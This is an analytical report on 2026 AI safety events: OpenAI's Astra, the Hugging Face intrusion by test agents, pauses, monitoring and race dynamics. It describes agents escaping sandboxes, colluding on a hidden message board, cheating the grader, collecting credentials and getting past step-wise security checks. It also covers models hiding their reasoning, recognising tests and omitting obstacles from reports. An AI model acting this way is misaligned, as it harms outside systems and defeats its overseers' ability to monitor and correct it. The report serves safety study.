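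How much choice OpenAI has about keeping reasoning readable depends on why Astra became harder to monitor. If a particular training method was the cause, OpenAI could drop that method. If greater capability was the cause, OpenAI could follow all its own rules and still lose readable reasoning, unless it finds a remedy or stops making models more capable.

### How much restraint OpenAI showed

Two days before Astra's release, reports appeared that it used a looped transformer, also known as recurrent depth. In one severe early reaction, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. The 2025 call had asked developers to consider whether to proceed with such an architecture and to document the decision, but it had not set a redline against using one.

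Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If GPT-4 had 100 layers, that would allow up to six passes through the block in the illustrative network above. Several critics were relieved, though they still feared where the method would lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might, and urged him to work for an industry-wide standard.

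If Pachocki's account is right, OpenAI held back from making its models cheaper or more capable. That supports the optimistic side, but it is weak evidence about what developers will do when holding back means giving up a lot. OpenAI took some of the benefit, and outsiders can't tell how much it gave up, or whether deeper looping would have worked. The commercial incentives have also changed since o1-preview. At that time, OpenAI could protect its models' reasoning from rivals by hiding the text from users, while still being able to monitor it. Latent reasoning offers the same protection and may be cheaper to run, but OpenAI's monitors can't read it either.

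Some people at OpenAI doubt that readable reasoning is worth defending as a principle. Joshua Achiam argued that it was always too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop for safety and that companies should not coordinate around it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that developers should not break a useful method early just because it will eventually fail, especially without a replacement. Shavit's argument is stronger, provided that developers use the extra time to build something else. Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that directly read a network's internal activity, but such monitors are still research projects.

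### A limit without a number

In Astra's system card, OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

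Neither statement defines the limit. OpenAI could use several measures, such as the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches, but it has not said which measure counts, what score would be too low, or who would decide. OpenAI evidently accepted the decline from Sol to Astra, since it released Astra, and without a numerical limit it could accept the next decline too. The exception for new ways of showing alignment is reasonable in principle, but OpenAI would apparently judge for itself whether it had found one.

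Rivals could also match a specific limit, and outside assessors could test for it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an observer who says Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang were central to efforts to agree a standard across companies. The 2025 call's lead authors were Korbak and Balesni. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers around the start of October 2026.

OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. They replied that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve monitoring, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak believes he was fired for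 warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. OpenAI denies this and says its investigation found a further breach of trust, but it has not described that breach, and the public evidence isn't enough to show which account is right.

In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI agreed with the researchers that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). Korbak had said in September that the company considered a certain level of monitorability necessary and would soon explain its thinking, but the October statement did not specify a level.

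## Training for long autonomous tasks, 2026

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger warned about long-horizon training, though he thought the danger still lay ahead. He expected developers to manage alignment if they only had to train away misbehaviour they could easily detect, such as reward hacking, and he compared the difficulty of that job to building a steam engine. He thought the job might be as hard as the Apollo programme if a model could behave well for bad reasons and hide this. He considered the models of the time fairly well aligned, but he didn't think this ruled out the harder case, because people could still read what those models did and judge it.

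Hubinger thinks that light reinforcement learning mostly brings out characters the model learned to imitate in pretraining, but that enough training on long tasks will create an agent with consistent goals of its own. He expects this agent to fake good behaviour. Training could then no longer correct its goals, because it would earn the same reward whatever they were.

He made this prediction about six months before OpenAI began the training runs behind the best-known AI incident of 2026. He suggested that researchers could prepare by deliberately building models with the flaw and practising on them. He also suggested that companies could test models on records of real work done inside the company, which would make it harder for a model to behave well only in tests.

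### OpenAI's long-running model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and staff were using it on a limited basis under monitoring. On 20 July, OpenAI described several things the model had done that the company's evaluations had not captured.

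In one case, OpenAI set the model to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. OpenAI quickly closed the post but couldn't undo the leak, because other contestants had already seen the method and went on to set a series of records with it. The leak did no obvious harm.

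This kind of persistence makes small weaknesses in a barrier much more important. If each attempt to get past the barrier has an independent chance $p$ of working, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$, the chance that a single attempt gets through, is 1%, a model gets through about 10% of the time with 10 attempts, 63% with 100, and 99% with 500. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts aren't, because a model can learn from its failures. Unless a barrier has no weakness, it can therefore seem adequate with one generation of models and fail with the next because the newer models try more times, even if they are no more skilful at each attempt.

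The model also got around controls through sequences of steps. When a security check blocked it from obtaining private solutions that other systems had submitted to a problem, it got past the check in steps that could each look acceptable, and it openly told the user what it was doing. Many controls on AI assistants examine one action at a time, so they can miss a plan that looks wrong only as a whole.

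OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. A model that has forgotten a rule can break it without any motive, so some of what looks like disobedience may be a lack of ability, which is easier to fix with training.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new evaluations and trained the model to remember its instructions, which kept the model aligned through longer runs. OpenAI also built a monitor that reviews everything the model has done in a session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

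To check these repairs, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model explored other machines on OpenAI's network without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, and the incident stayed minor only because the command happened to time out.

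OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It concluded that iterative deployment had worked, because limited access had let it find and repair gaps before giving the model to more people. The claim seems fair for this model, since OpenAI completed every step of the correction loop within months, while the model was still inside the company. The replay check was narrow, though, because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to failures like those it replayed, and the model did not always attempt the same thing when replayed.

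On the day this account appeared, OpenAI's investigators connected a different group of its agents with an attack on another company.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company had no plans to release. During the test, the agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

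OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but the agents set up a message board and shared their discoveries. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an independent investigation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

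The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Greenblatt reports that within four hours they found a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it. OpenAI says they kept going, though most already had the right answer, because some had read online that the test also checked how an agent found it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack at Hugging Face could not have raised their scores. This false belief about the grader helped cause a real attack. Højmark and colleagues had earlier changed o3's behaviour in experiments by changing its beliefs about the grader.

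Hard tasks made this much worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These tasks may have had no solution, and OpenAI had trained a model that rarely gave up. The 198 tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agents that reasoned the most about their tasks also caused most of the damage.

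Training had encouraged the behaviour behind the attack in at least two ways. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating, a known problem with RL on checkable tasks, became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. OpenAI also deliberately trains some agents to cooperate on shared tasks, and it believes the unauthorised communication grew out of this.

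Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed part of the problem, because an agent that respects limits when alone may give them up when others urge it on. Some agents read the message board, decided the group was doing something unethical and refused to join. Another stopped because it reasoned that it should not harm real systems, but resumed when a fellow agent posted permission to proceed with a six-minute deadline, as if this were proper authorisation.

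In the attack, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is close to the resource-seeking Hubinger expected long tasks to reward, and it supports that part of his prediction. But the agents were pursuing a test score, and they wrote about their plans openly enough for investigators to reconstruct them. The attack is therefore little evidence that training has produced the kind of agent Hubinger feared most, one that hides lasting goals behind good behaviour.

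Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. These cases are less clearly alignment failures because of the configuration errors, but both companies' agents treated outsiders' computers as part of the test. Companies that train their models in similar ways may have similar failures at about the same time.

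### Two months of warning signs

OpenAI later reconstructed how the behaviour developed:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking others for a missing file | Nothing recorded |
| Late May | Some gained access to the internet | A team noticed this and some message board activity |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use made a shared service fail | Opened a security incident, repaired the service and resumed testing |
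| 8 July | Set up the message board again | Nothing recorded |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing recorded |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Noticed unusual activity and began stopping the tests |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. By then, 68 days had passed since the first note. The early July repair had erased the message board only as a side effect, because the leaders responsible for it did not know what the agents had been using the board for.

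OpenAI had better defences than it was using. It monitored the chains of thought in many training runs and in most of its internal programming work, but not in these tests. It later ran its current monitors on the records and concluded that the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a separate test built after the attack, giving a model ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software made it more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it.

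These findings make the attack look preventable. This partly supports the optimistic case, since OpenAI didn't need a scientific breakthrough to stop it. But OpenAI also failed to use information that its staff had collected weeks earlier. The company's critics have had to rely mainly on OpenAI for information about this failure. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on six days of work at OpenAI's premises for METR and Redwood Research. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so they did not cover the weeks in which the company missed the early signs.

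Even with better security, the agents would still have been inclined to cheat. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded this was a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI has since begun rewarding models for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken or impossible, and for distrusting instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

### Pausing and restarting

OpenAI first responded by stopping its most capable models from doing research work in which they could run code or reach the internet. It then restarted each kind of work once it judged that work safe. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was also cautious because by then it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached the most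 dangerous level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, and used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test the new safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it restarted the large run on 28 August. Optimists say that developers can take this approach with a new regime because they control when to increase the scale, but OpenAI introduced the stricter sequence only after its agents had attacked another company.

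OpenAI accepted a substantial increase in computing for new safety monitoring that does not make its models more capable. It now requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. If half of the computing power for running models went to monitored ones, the total would rise by about 10%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI does not plan to pass the cost on to customers, and that it did not say how much of its computing power it monitors.

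Anthropic, by contrast, said publicly in mid-August that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Both companies stopped some of their work, but neither stopped developing AI.

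OpenAI's first repairs soon failed. On 20 September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. In the same week, it disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) also reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

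During this second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. ANI quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, but found no easy route that also hid their activity from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training with internet access blocked on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

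Attacking its own defences was a good way for OpenAI to find the next failure before an accident revealed it, but it is less clear whether 11 days was long enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

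### Did training make Astra safer?

Pauses and stronger barriers limit what a model can do. To find out whether it had also changed what its models try to do, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face attack. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment, where they could try to solve the task or attack tempting targets in the surrounding systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the targets in 56% of runs. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks honestly.

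This large difference is consistent with OpenAI's claim that better training made Astra more willing to respect limits. OpenAI credits several changes, including interventions in pretraining and more careful grading in reinforcement learning. The comparison can't show which of them helped, because Astra differs from Sol in many ways.

The result also doesn't show that the rate is zero in ordinary use. If OpenAI had run the test 100 times and seen no attacks, the true rate could still be almost 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 1,200 agents, that would be about 35 attackers, and in July agents that found a way through showed others how to follow. A developer who runs huge numbers of agents therefore has to measure very small rates.

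A bigger problem is that OpenAI designed the test around an attack it already knew about. A model could learn not to attack the systems around an impossible hacking task and still misbehave on a long task of another kind. It might also recognise the test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as already highly aware of when it is being tested, sometimes without writing this down. Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than Sol's, so reading it is a less reliable way to tell whether it has recognised the test.

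In late September, OpenAI held back the next version of Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised Astra for staying within its authorised scope. So the company could not count on a gain in one version carrying over to the next, even within the same family of models. But this time it measured the problem and gave up a planned release because of it.

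OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead. Mowshowitz quotes its system card as reporting results similar to the first Astra's on most alignment evaluations. The new model was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. The scores alone don't show this, but the same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour if a model recognises more of its tests.

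### Closer scrutiny in November

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements to give four outside organisations access to its unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for secretly working against their developers. The agreements address the weakness of relying on a developer's own tests, and they cover training as well as the finished model.

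In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators in September. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

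California also sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and the 80 incidents could vary widely in seriousness.

On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that some staff at both companies doubted they could ever safely release their newest models. One of the two main worries was reinforcement learning, which can teach capable models to game their rewards and get around restrictions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The other was that models increasingly conceal their reasoning, and that the most advanced ones reportedly write misleading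 explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If this is accurate, the failures are moving towards the kind Hubinger considered hard. However, the sources were anonymous and disagreed with each other. Some thought developers could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models.

Neither company announced a general halt. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), Anthropic said it had delayed a stage of pretraining to strengthen security, and earlier in November it reported temporarily suspending some of the tests that gave models internet access.

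### Correction after survivable failures

Researchers had foreseen much of what went wrong in 2026, but their predictions weren't specific enough for OpenAI to know what to test. Hubinger had identified the training regime and the resource-seeking it might reward. A commenter on his essay pointed out that he had left out group failures, since an organisation of agents can be misaligned even if every agent in it is aligned. Neither predicted that agents in separate tests would find one another and work together. OpenAI learned this only by observing the agents, and by September its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included tests for unintended communication between agents.

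OpenAI phased in the model its staff used, and this worked well, but its research model attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released it to anyone. Developers could once safely start a new training regime in the laboratory, because a chatbot that only wrote text harmed nobody until people acted on its answers. An agent that can reach the internet during training or testing can harm outsiders immediately. An Anthropic spokesperson made the related point in November that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Small trials still help, but only if the barriers around them work, and persistent agents are good at finding weaknesses in those barriers.

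Monitoring was the easiest failure to fix, because OpenAI already had suitable monitors but had not switched them on. Correction has been less complete. OpenAI changed its training, security and monitoring within weeks of the attack, but another research model reached the internet in September, and GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the company's standard for staying within its instructions. Later versions may show that the repairs are gradually working, but so far OpenAI has had to keep making them while it trains more capable models in the same way.

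OpenAI could make these repairs only because the failures were survivable. Its agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. For those eight days, the outcome depended largely on the agents' goal, which happened to be a better test score. Afterwards, OpenAI could still quarantine the model's weights and retrain its successors. It might not have been able to correct a model that had the same freedom for eight days, could copy itself elsewhere and had a reason to avoid shutdown.

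Optimists can reply that people learn from survivable failures to avoid worse ones, and that a model capable of irreversible harm would probably come after many weaker models whose failures gave warning. The events of 2026 support this up to a point, since the Hugging Face attack led to stricter training, costly monitoring and a cancelled release. But the reply holds only if developers react faster as their models become more capable. OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something worrying, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI says such monitoring would have been fast enough in July. In September, however, the mechanism for shutting down the escaped model failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

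## Competition and the freedom to go slowly, 2023 to December 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks, and the company then resumed the same kind of training. Pessimists argue that a developer can't stop for much longer than that, because its rivals will overtake it. If so, developers' freedom to choose their training regimes matters little, since competition has already narrowed the choice to the fastest one.

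### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this argument into a small mathematical model. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

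Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

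$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity grows. Safety rises with $\mu$, because skimping on precautions helps a team less when capabilities vary widely.

Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. To win, the second team has to set its safety at least $\Delta$ below the leader's, which is worth at most $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The challenge stops being worthwhile when these are equal, so the leader can afford a safety level of

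$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to the maximum of 1. In this version, a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

In a third version, each team knows its own capability $x$ and nobody else's. It then chooses $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, again up to 1, so only the weaker teams take risks. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for the overall chance of disaster give these results when $\mu = 2$:

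| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity generally raise the risk here, and so does more knowledge, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. But if teams know only their own capability and $\mu$ is large, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak team that takes chances is less likely to win. AI companies are probably closest to the last column, since they publish test scores with most releases, although they can keep quiet about models they haven't released.

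Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. They also suggest favouring research in which taking risks brings little advantage. Keeping capabilities secret would help in some cases, but they point out that it makes trust harder to build.

They were writing about precautions in general and did not discuss training regimes. Applying their model here means treating the early adoption of a poorly understood regime as a low choice of $s$. That seems reasonable, because the developer is skipping the time needed to find out how the regime fails.

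Some other assumptions in the race model fit the AI industry badly. In the model, the race ends once one company wins, but AI companies have overtaken each other many times, and a company that loses the lead can regain it. A single winner becomes more realistic if AI starts to automate AI research, because a short lead might then become permanent. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the race model, but OpenAI never planned to release the AI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Safety is also purely a disadvantage in the race model.

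### How long a lead lasts

Lead time is how far a developer is ahead of its nearest rival, and nobody can measure it exactly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, offers a rough substitute. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models then held first place in the period up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each, and none led for 100 days.

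Seven weeks probably understates how long a company can stay ahead, because the model that takes the lead sometimes comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, and o1 led for another 98, so OpenAI held first place for more than six months just after introducing a new training regime. Epoch AI also counts any higher estimated score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

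The gap between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, also matters because developers can't recall open-weight models. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. This estimate used a lenient test, which counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 index points, which the leading models take almost seven months to gain at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

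The real gap may be wider still, because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

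These figures let us estimate how far a developer would fall behind during a delay. The comparison below is only an illustration, and it assumes that the developer makes no progress during the delay while everyone else continues at the usual pace.

| Delay | Index points forgone | Share of a typical stay in first place (7 weeks) | Share of the lead over open-weight models (4 months) | Share of the lead over Chinese models (7 months) |
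|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause | 0.5 | 29% | 11% | 7% |
| Six-week delay | 1.6 | 86% | 34% | 20% |
| Six-month correction | 7.0 | 373% | 150% | 86% |

On these assumptions, a leading developer that pauses for two weeks has a good chance of keeping its lead. A six-month correction would last several times longer than it takes to lose first place, and open-weight models would also pass the developer in that time. Some corrections take even longer, such as the partial remedy for reward hacking, which took 14 months.

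The table omits several factors that could make a pause less damaging. A developer can keep working on other things during a pause, and it can repair many failures while training continues. Rivals may stop as well, or may have been relying on the leader's progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which benefit from having capable American models available. A developer can also lose first place on an index without losing customers. On the other hand, the table assumes a steady rate of progress. If AI speeds up AI research, the same two-week pause will put a developer further behind in 2027 than it would have in 2026.

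### From a promise to pause to a call for law

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

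The new condition resembles the leader's rule in the race model, where precautions depend on $\Delta$. Anthropic could defend it by saying that if only careful companies stop, careless ones will take the lead. But the condition also weakens the commitment in a close race, when every company has the strongest reason to skimp on precautions. Since most leads last only weeks, the condition could often excuse Anthropic from pausing.

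In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers slow or pause together if AI began improving itself faster than people could manage the risks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The company loosely modeled the idea on arms-control agreements for nuclear missiles. It said the leading companies would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down".

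In July, staff at AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", about deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, the letter claims that companies are close to fully automating this research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter on their official accounts. Sam Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

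Supporters distinguished pacing from pausing. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine on the back. Mowshowitz adds that most signatories want AI to progress at least as fast as the letter's opponents do, but object to something far faster. So a company could endorse the letter without agreeing to slow down.

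The demands became more specific in September, after the Hugging Face attack. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's request for mandatory national safety rules for only the few companies building the most capable systems. He also asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't make safe enough.

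Three days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever others did.
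2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying them.

Amodei's argument for slowing down now is about iterative alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. That is much longer than a typical lead, so no company could provide the time by slowing down alone. His plan therefore depends on the second and third steps, which Anthropic can't take by itself.

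He also favours checkpoints over an open-ended pause, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. Such checkpoints suit ordinary scaling better than regime changes, because a new regime can alter a model's motives before it raises the model's scores, and a checkpoint based on capability alone would miss that.

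Within two days, leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call (Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026). Altman promised to match the commitment on outside evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

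The American government did not provide the help Amodei had asked for. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The president also refused to slow the technology, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*. If an auditor found a reason for one company to stop, that company would still have to stop alone.

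*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is useful for judging how far all this went. It describes four ways to make developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities:

- developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure;
- developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions;
- one auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails;
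- the law requires tests and pauses.

By December 2026, the leading American developers had only the first. They had begun to let in outside evaluators, as the third would require, but no company had to pause because an evaluator found a problem at another company.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he said no incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety and related teams, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller experiments continued,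 which would make up for part of the lost time.

Anthropic also began experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let regulators block models whose safeguards don't match their abilities. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next one, as iterative alignment requires.

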